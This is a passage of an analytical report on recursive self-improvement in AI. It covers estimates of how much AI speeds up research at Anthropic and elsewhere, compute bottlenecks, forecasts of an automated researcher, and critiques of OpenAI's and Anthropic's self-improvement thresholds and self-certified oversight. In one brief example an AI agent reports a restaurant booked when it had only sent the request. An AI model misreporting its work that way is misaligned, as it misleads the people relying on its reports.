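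That is far above the other estimates. Anthropic's survey in March gave a median of 4. Kwa inferred about 2.8 from the growth in code. His estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 under a range of assumptions about how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work, or between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI mainly speeds up code of little importance. Some of the gap could be real, since Anthropic's models improved between spring and autumn and Kwa left out any help with work other than coding. But the informal reports have all the weaknesses of staff surveys, and their agreement with Cotra's figure is weak evidence because that figure depends on a doubling that is itself uncertain.

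A smaller acceleration would fit the other estimates better. If overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4, as in METR's analysis of all developers, the same first steps would imply that researchers are only 2.6 to 3.2 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's figure. So the range from 1.4 to 2 covers quite different situations, from AI being a very good assistant to AI having transformed the work of the whole staff.

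### Are there more discoveries?

If AI is making research faster, the results should eventually show up outside the laboratory. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected all the public data they could find on discoveries over time in three fields and looked for changes in the trends. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports, as "very loose observations", that the discovery of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, while the discovery of optimisations, such as faster algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically.

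The result for mathematics is the hardest to interpret, because a minor lemma counts as much as a famous theorem. It also predates the autumn of 2026, when mathematics changed a great deal. The result for optimisations matters most here, because much of algorithmic progress consists of finding more efficient ways to do a computation. It is consistent with METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents made only small improvements to code that experts had already refined.

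Anthropic's pace could have doubled while public optimisations showed so little change because the company may not publish what it finds. METR considers it quite plausible that laboratories are making discoveries they don't disclose. AI may also help more with other work, such as building training environments and running experiments, than with finding new algorithms. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would help decide between these explanations. Until similar estimates are public, the study is a reason to doubt how widely the acceleration extends, but not strong evidence against it.

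### From speed to feedback

A doubled pace of research does not show how strong the feedback is. One large improvement in AI assistance would speed up research for a while, but the growth rate would gradually fall back towards its old level as ideas became harder to find.

In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch index increased research effort by at least 15%. They estimated the actual increase at roughly 9%.

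Under this model, for example, Anthropic would have met the condition of 15% per point if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scored one point higher, had made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of 9% is probably too high. It comes from engineers' reports about their own productivity, and labour is only one input to research. If the pace of research scales with labour to the power of 0.55, as in the estimate Kwa uses, a fourfold gain in labour over 16 points would speed up research by only about 5% per point. That is below even the lower threshold of 7%, which applies if algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year.

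The economists also show how to estimate the actual gain per index point from spending. Suppose a company chooses its mix of staff, experiments and AI agents to get the most research for its money. The gain from one extra point is then the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, multiplied by a factor for the value of better models relative to more copies of the old ones. Older studies imply a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. If agents took 10% of the spending, an extra point would add only 1.5% to 3%. For a gain of 15%, agents would have to take at least half of all research spending at the higher factor, and all of it at the lower one.

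The method gives only a rough estimate but shows what to track. No company publishes that share, and the studies behind the factor compared different tasks and model generations. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it started at 1% or less. If spending on agents keeps growing faster than spending on everything else, this part of the feedback loop will get stronger.

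But the same growth could raise the threshold. If total research effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, the return to research would fall from 1 to about 0.68 and each index point would have to add about 23%. A company that spends far more on agents but finds new methods no faster is getting a lower return on its research, even though AI is doing more of it.

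Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. They say, for example, that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's test of research judgement on sessions that had gone wrong, Mythos Preview's suggestions beat the researchers' 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This test shows that models are becoming more useful, but not that each extra point of capability adds more than the last. The comparison of GPT models addresses that directly, but nobody measured the gains in a controlled way. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loops are strengthening, but there is no reliable estimate of how fast.

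### The compute bottleneck

AI research needs both thinking and experiments. If a developer automates the thinking, the supply of chips for experiments may then limit progress. How soon that happens depends on how much extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully or learning more from small ones.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is above 1, the inputs replace each other well. When it is below 1, each is of little use without the other. The table shows what happens to total research effort when labour grows and compute for experiments stays fixed, in a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight:

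| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

In the top row, increasing labour a thousandfold achieves barely more than increasing it a hundredfold. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out whether an explosion is possible once AI can fully replace human researchers but the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is below 1, better algorithms can cause an explosion only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed human staff could have caused one without AI. They consider that condition fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

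To estimate σ, they looked at how AI developers responded to prices. If developers shift strongly towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to staff, the two are probably good substitutes. Their 27 observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Counting compute in the ordinary way, they found a σ of 2.58, which would be easily high enough to allow an explosion.

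They then measured compute instead by the number of experiments near frontier size it could run, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two results conflict because computation became much cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a unit of computation halves, frontier models come to need ten times as much computation, and wages double. Relative to wages, a unit of computation then costs a quarter of what it did, but a frontier experiment costs 2.5 times as much. Suppose the developer also spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If we measure the research input in units of computation, the developer is shifting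 spending toward the input that became cheaper, as it would if compute could replace staff. If we measure it in frontier experiments, the developer is spending more on an input that became more expensive, as it would if it could not do without those experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The data are better for the one based on ordinary compute, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result, and it did. The estimate based on frontier experiments has a serious weakness too. Lacking figures for research compute, they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. An error in that ratio would not matter if it were the same throughout, but could badly distort the result if it changed over time.

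METR's assessment offers a rough check. In the top row of the table, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, whereas Cotra's calculation requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of 2.5 to 3. If Anthropic's pace has doubled mainly because of AI, then either research depends less on compute than that row assumes, or AI is also helping researchers learn more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu assume that the second effect is absent, because they account for people extrapolating from small experiments to large models but not for AI doing it better. If people needed a test a hundredth the size of a frontier run to predict its result, and AI needed one only a thousandth the size, the same chips could run ten times as many of these tests.

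Training compute can limit the loop too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements work best, or only, in very large models. In their extreme example, capability is training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing unless compute also grows. They add that the pattern may exist only because developers with fast-growing supplies of compute had no reason to look for methods that worked without it. If compute became scarce, both people and AI might start looking for such methods. That could happen soon, as local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

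### "Lossy self-improvement" and its critics

In an Interconnects essay, Lambert goes further than the bottleneck argument and argues that self-improvement loses too much to friction to cause a fast takeoff. Lambert accepts that coding assistants are transforming research jobs and that AI makes very hard technical problems more manageable.

One reader replied on the same page to ask whether the friction in Lambert's argument was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Another reply, written in the voice of an AI agent, gave an example of lossy improvement. The agent writes itself a rule after each mistake, but the rule preserves only part of what went wrong. One such mistake was reporting that a restaurant was booked when it had only sent the request. The example illustrates Lambert's term but has little to do with training a more capable model.

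Lambert's friction could shrink in one part of the work while still holding back another. Human review of code was a bottleneck at Anthropic until the company automated part of it. For training data, Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering gives a one-time boost, while AI could keep designing new reinforcement learning environments. Chips are harder to replace, because even an excellent researcher needs them to run experiments.

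METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is the strongest evidence against Lambert's view. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell which kinds of friction METR considered. A year is also a short time to judge a claim of diminishing returns. Lambert expected progress to look closer to linear than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues treat a straight line on the Epoch index as exponential growth in capability, and Anthropic's line has become steeper, so Lambert's forecast did badly in 2026 on that scale. Counted in index points, progress was roughly linear before October 2025 and has been roughly linear since, at a faster rate.

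### What the evidence shows under each definition

If recursive self-improvement means any feedback from AI to AI progress, the evidence for it is overwhelming. According to The Decoder, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding tool in February 2025, and it now writes most of it. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months. Even if AI speeds up research by a factor of no more than 1.1, the company still uses it to build new models, which then help build the next ones.

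It is still unclear whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to create strong feedback. Anthropic's progress has accelerated, and AI is probably the main reason, but the company was also adding staff and chips throughout. The available calibration puts the feedback below the self-sustaining level, but the margin of error includes that level. The next year of AECI scores should be more informative than the last. The scores are now rising by about 29 points a year, nearly twice the old rate. If a single improvement in AI assistance caused the change, the rate should gradually fall back towards 15 points a year unless the assistance keeps growing. If the feedback is self-sustaining, the rate should rise well above 29 even without faster growth in staff or compute. Telling these cases apart would require Anthropic to publish its staff and compute figures, or show them to a group like METR.

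METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggest it may soon.

Experiments outside the companies test how much of the research process agents can manage. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had to write their own papers, which were reviewed by researchers who had worked on the original submissions. Because those submissions were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training, and the reviewers knew from experience where the difficulties lay. This is a more demanding test than a benchmark with an automatic score, but it consists of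 only two case studies, too few for a success rate, and people chose the research questions.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent with written instructions chose its own research questions and carried them through to five finished papers, with no research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a conference workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated them low on novelty and generality. These ratings are uncertain because nobody had checked the AI reviewers against human decisions. In trial runs, the kind of research the agent did also changed with the one or two sentences a person had written to set the area.

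## How do forecasters use the concept, and does it help them?

The simplest way to forecast AI is to plot past results and extend the line. That works while progress keeps coming from the same sources at the same rate. Recursive self-improvement is one reason to expect a change, because AI may do research at a different pace than people do. Forecasters use the concept to mark the point beyond which they no longer trust past rates.

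Past rates can mislead for other reasons too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, extends METR's trend in time horizons and then corrects it. Growth in chips, investment and recruitment may slow, which would slow the trend, while automated research would speed it up. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, the time horizon must at some point become infinite, so the trend may speed up even without automated research.

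### How far a faster pace moves a date

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a milestone is eight years away at the old pace, and that the pace then doubles for a year. The new date depends on what happens afterwards:

| Pace of progress | Years of old-pace progress made in 2027 | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 1 | Start of 2035 |
| Doubles in 2027, then falls back | 2 | Start of 2034 |
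| Doubles in 2027 and stays there | 2 | Start of 2031 |
| Doubles in 2027 and again every year | 2 | Spring of 2029 |

The dates in the last three rows differ by almost five years, but an observer at the end of 2027 could not distinguish the rows. Choosing between them requires a view about feedback. The choice does not affect a milestone only two years away, which arrives at the end of 2027 in all three.

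Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a near milestone of this kind in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

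Several of their methods leave out further feedback. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model includes feedback, and its median is February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match their reading of METR's report, in which AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a few months earlier than the straight-line estimate, partly because the simulations they keep usually begin with AI that has better research judgement.

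The forecast depends much more on the 1.7 speedup, which comes from METR's highly uncertain estimates. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speedup by November, so either the model was badly off or the estimate is too high. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and asks why forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

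### Which event does each forecast date?

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, because automated research would compress so much progress into a single year.

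The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In autumn 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. But AI has mostly answered questions that people had already posed, and has shown little sign of inventing new fields. Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, where developers want any recipe that trains a better model and care little about theory for its own sake.

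Salvaggio doubts that skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to the rest of research. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents coped with the engineering but kept pursuing an approach after it had plainly failed. The dispute is empirical, and better experiments could settle it, but two case studies can't. Evidence from mathematics can't settle it either, because a computer can check a proof without the expensive training runs that some ideas in AI need.

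Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also disagree about what will happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports their odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil says about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They disagree about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which better AI uses a fixed pool of chips so much more efficiently that the feedback runs through many orders of magnitude before it dies out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this scenario high odds.

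Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040, and Patel's date is 2030. The two dates may not be comparable, because the introduction to the debate does not define full automation, which could mean automating AI research, all office work, or physical jobs as well. Erdil's date is also compatible with his 20%, since someone who thinks an early explosion is possible but unlikely can expect full automation to take until 2040 without one.

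OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a goal, and Altman warned that the company might completely fail to meet it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI's description of the event has also changed. In October 2025 Pachocki spoke of a fully autonomous researcher able to run independent projects, according to The Decoder. OpenAI now describes an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". A system that needed supervision would fit only the second description.

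In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark gives a more than 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement "happens" by the end of 2028. He explains this as a system that could plausibly build its own successor. That is a weaker condition, because a company might have such a system and still keep its human researchers.

| Event | Date or odds | Must AI be able to manage without people? | Must progress speed up? |
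|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Not by definition | No |
| A company would sooner lose its researchers than its AI | Likely in 2027 | Not by definition | No |
| An automated researcher works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 | No | No |
| AI could plausibly build its successor alone | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Yes | No |
| An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any expert | About 20% or over 50% before 2029 | Not by definition | Yes |

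Only the last event requires progress to speed up, so a forecaster could accept the first four dates and still side with Erdil.

Other apparent disagreements disappear once it is clear which event is being forecast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress described in the essay. Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. The reader was judging from an ordinary job, while the forecast was about AI research, so both could be right. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) argues that a crude form is already under way, so on the loosest meaning there is no date left to forecast.

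### How would anyone know that a milestone had arrived?

Forecasters have defined narrower milestones to avoid these confusions. AI 2027 used a "superhuman coder", and the group's later forecasts use an "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Similarly, a superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

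A company is unlikely ever to have to choose between AI alone and people alone, so nobody can directly observe which it would prefer. The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because a company might prefer AI alone to people alone and still do best with both, which matches Cotra's "parity". In the 2025 version of the model, a superhuman AI researcher makes all human researchers obsolete, which is closer to "supremacy". A company could pass the test well before its AI reached that level.

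Forecasters therefore use proxies. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The date moved partly because of faster progress and partly because Kokotajlo had lowered the standard, cutting the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

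By August the group preferred to track coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. The AI Futures Project estimated that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is now 3, the excess must grow from 2 to 19, which takes about 3.2 doublings, or 16 months at Kokotajlo's median of five months each. The full model requires an uplift of 32, which would take about 20 months. The higher cutoff adds only four months, whereas a doubling time of ten months would double the wait. On these assumptions an error in the cutoff matters less than an error in the growth rate, but both calculations start from the current uplift, which companies learn mainly by asking their staff.

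METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Kwa, forecasts when a given percentage of AI R&D will be automated. By Amdahl's law, automating 99% of the tasks lets people do the rest a hundred times as fast, provided AI never slows the work. Research also needs compute, so the model raises the gain in labour to a small power. With a power of 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold gain increases research output only 3.2-fold if staff and compute stay fixed. Kwa assumes that automation never reaches 100% and that growth is faster than exponential only if the inputs grow that way. Because staff and compute keep increasing, most simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

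Judging whether AI had reached 99% would require a fixed list of tasks and a weight for each. A survey of how researchers spend their time would not work because, as OpenAI points out, the tasks that AI cannot do take up a growing share of that time. OpenAI changed the definition of its own "research intern" milestone from an effect to an ability. In 2025 the intern was supposed to speed up human research significantly. The 2026 definition requires it to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself chose the definition, made the measurements and announced that it had met the goal.

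Forecasting platforms try to solve this problem by publishing the criteria in advance. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the question *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires a single AI system to identify changes to its own training, architecture or inference pipeline, make them, and gain at least 5% on a standardised benchmark. The system must do this three times in a row without human intervention between cycles, and someone independent must verify the result. Choosing from a menu of human-designed improvements does not count.

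In March 2026 the market gave a 26% chance of this before October 2027 and 50% before December 2029. Future Shock, whose methodology the question uses, predicted July 2027, give or take six months. The two forecasts use the same definition, so they differ on when it will be met.

These criteria test autonomy but not speed. A system could meet them with three gains of 5%, which compound to about 16%, even if each cycle took a year. A laboratory whose AI tripled the pace of research would not qualify if a person approved every new model. The 5% is also ambiguous. It could mean 5% of the current score or five points, so a system that scores 20 might need to reach 21 or 25. A judge would also have to decide whether the range of changes people set for A-Evolve-Training counts as a menu.

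Looser criteria can drive forecasters away. On Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?*, one trader sold their position and stopped betting because the criteria were subjective. Another objected that the question required AI to brainstorm, and proposed judging only the research it produced. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply its own definition of "powerful AI" before assigning Anthropic's prediction a probability of about 6%.

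### METR's forecasting pilot

An acceleration factor avoids any judgement about who does the research. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general questions. It asked them about a threefold acceleration in effective compute, the computing power that older methods would need to match a newer model. This meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

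Effective compute grows multiplicatively, so tripling the pace of progress means cubing the annual growth factor. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow a millionfold in six years. To do so in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The researchers then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians moved closer, to 20.5% and 18%, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised theirs. Neither group would have learned much from results above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, since many participants already expected them by 2027. The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters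 remained much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. They disagreed partly because superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such changes. But the experts also generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on that, so people were imagining different events even though the question was carefully worded.

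METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, the experts were not representative of the field, and on several questions the answers differed by orders of magnitude. The measure also depends on a hypothetical panel that compares the economic value of very different models. METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, but this finding cannot settle the question because it used benchmark scores from one company and a 2024–2025 baseline.

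### Should forecasters drop the term?

The case for dropping the concept is strongest when the forecast event is near. Extrapolations without further feedback already put a superhuman researcher in 2027 or 2028, and Kwa's model produces enormous gains without an explosion. Assumptions about feedback and curvature can also affect a forecast more than the data do. In the AI Futures Model, one setting controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. According to METR's note, changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the right value for that setting.

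Such choices can shift a forecast by years. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model, mainly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November the group thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) distrusts short timelines, partly because the culture around the San Francisco laboratories amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule.

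But forecasters cannot tell from the date of a milestone what will happen next. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, simulations of what follows a superhuman researcher range from superintelligence within months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until the developer gets more chips. The outcome depends largely on whether AI's research judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. At the time, Eli Lifland gave only a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder.

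The rate of progress alone can also mislead, because a new training method can raise it without RSI. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models. Mowshowitz accepts that RSI has no single starting moment, but finds it useful to name the stage at which people are less and less involved and each gain leads to faster gains. Because that stage combines autonomy with acceleration, it is a reasonable description of what the forecasters are worried about but a poor event to bet on.

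Forecasters need the mechanism most when they ask what would happen if companies changed their behaviour. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to study the effect of making companies wait before using each new AI in their own research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with the previous AI, which was only slightly weaker. These figures are only as reliable as the forecasting model, but a trend line over calendar time could not produce them, because it does not represent which AI is doing the research. Forecasters could also answer such questions without the term "RSI", by using an estimate of feedback strength, which Whitfill and Cunningham recommend in their note for METR. That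 would improve dated predictions, because readers who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether "RSI by 2028" had come true.

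## How have AI companies turned the idea into thresholds, and do they work?

Safety frameworks are published policies in which AI developers link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to halt development if a model becomes "capable of recursively self improving" before the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for much the same event. The frameworks are voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold.

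### The thresholds as they stand

OpenAI sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has one threshold, for automated research in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research.

| Level | What crosses it | What follows |
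|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Security, monitoring and alignment work, and an outside review if the public risk report leaves out important information |

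Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also has separate levels for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and AI that can automate the work of the company's research teams.

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. Before then, self-improvement belonged to a broader category called model autonomy, which also covered AI that copies itself or acts alone for long periods. OpenAI separated it because rapid acceleration could be hard to track and its effects hard to predict. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, in a separate document on how it meets Californian and European legal requirements.

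The Critical level has the harshest consequence of the three, but OpenAI has not said what would end the halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company has yet to specify how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this could let OpenAI release a model with "critical risk", whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. To use the exception, OpenAI would have to announce it, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep stronger safeguards than the competitor.

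Anthropic's original 2023 policy was firmer. Under it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay in two situations, though it may pause in others. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead with a model past the threshold and cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

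Otherwise, crossing the threshold mostly commits Anthropic to work it already plans to do. For example, it intends to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. By April 2026, it had launched another part of this work, a set of ambitious security research projects. Anthropic also recommends that any developer past this point be able to show that even state-backed groups could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

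### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI equates recursive self-improvement with "fully automated AI R&D" and accepts either of two signs of it. The leading indicator, meant to give early warning, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster time, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

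The first sign is an ability and the second is a speed, so one could appear without the other. OpenAI could in principle reach five times its old pace while people still chose every research direction. It would then have to describe its research as fully automated when it was not, though either sign could be a good reason to stop.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the threshold takes effect too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI certifies its own compliance. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress could occur before the lagging indicator is met.

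That estimate depends on the meaning of "several months". If it means six, and the pace jumps straight from the 2024 rate to five times that rate, OpenAI would make 5 × 6 = 30 months of progress, or two and a half years, before it had to stop. If it means three, the total would be only 15 months. A real acceleration would take time to build up, and the progress made during that time would add to the total. In the six-month case, a steady climb from one to five times the old rate over two months would add half a year, for a total of three years. A climb lasting a year would add three years, for a total of five and a half.

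Three years of progress is therefore a reasonable estimate, and too low if the acceleration builds gradually. Six months of that progress would have happened at the old pace anyway, so in the simplest case the indicator lets through two extra years. At four weeks per generation, six months is also enough for six or seven successive models. Anthropic's policy illustrates a normal pace with ninefold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate effective compute triples in six months, but at five times the pace it grows 243-fold.

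The leading indicator should be triggered long before this happens. But according to the critique, an agent better than the best human scientists also comes too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI does not specify which tasks the agent must do, which scientists it must beat or how much it may cost to run. Anthropic's equivalent is somewhat clearer, since it specifies whom AI would have to replace and limits the cost, but no company is likely to stop its researchers from working to test whether AI can replace them.

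The lagging indicator has no unit for the size of an improvement. OpenAI decides what to call a new model and when to release it, and wrote in the same framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever. A new model every four weeks could be a much smaller improvement than o3 was over o1. Checking this would require a common scale for all the models, and OpenAI has not named one. This is hard to reconcile with its own criteria, under which it tracks a risk in this way only if it can measure the relevant capabilities.

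The High level has the same problem. The framework provides no way to convert agent hours, or anything else, into the impact of a mid-career engineer. OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday therefore can't be used to tell whether the level has been reached, even though it sounds close to an assistant for every researcher.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which GPT-5.5's documentation listed no outside evaluators. The critique proposes an independent judge and a halt at a fixed time horizon instead.

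Companies that assess their own models sometimes report results that are inconvenient for them. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, having rated earlier models as High. Cybersecurity is easier to test than self-improvement, because an attack on a well-defended system either works or fails. OpenAI would have to make an equally unwelcome announcement about self-improvement without such a clear result compelling it to do so.

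### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, a lower one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for AI that could dramatically speed up progress. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic described the speed-up as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the pace of progress. Doubling the pace is much harder. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive to achieve it.

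Anthropic changed the definition again in July. The threshold is now met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That pace must also be twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI was contributing much. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

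Suppose a company's models used to improve by at most 10 points a year. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so the models would now improve by only 5 points a year without AI, but with AI they improve by 12. AI has more than doubled the pace, but the company has not crossed the threshold because the pace is only 1.2 times the old record. Anthropic reasons that in such a case the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the help from AI, and progress would continue at much the same rate. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

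The July change makes sense for a threshold about acceleration, but it leaves a gap in oversight. The company in the example owes most of its progress to AI, yet it would fall outside Anthropic's threshold unless AI could replace its entire research staff.

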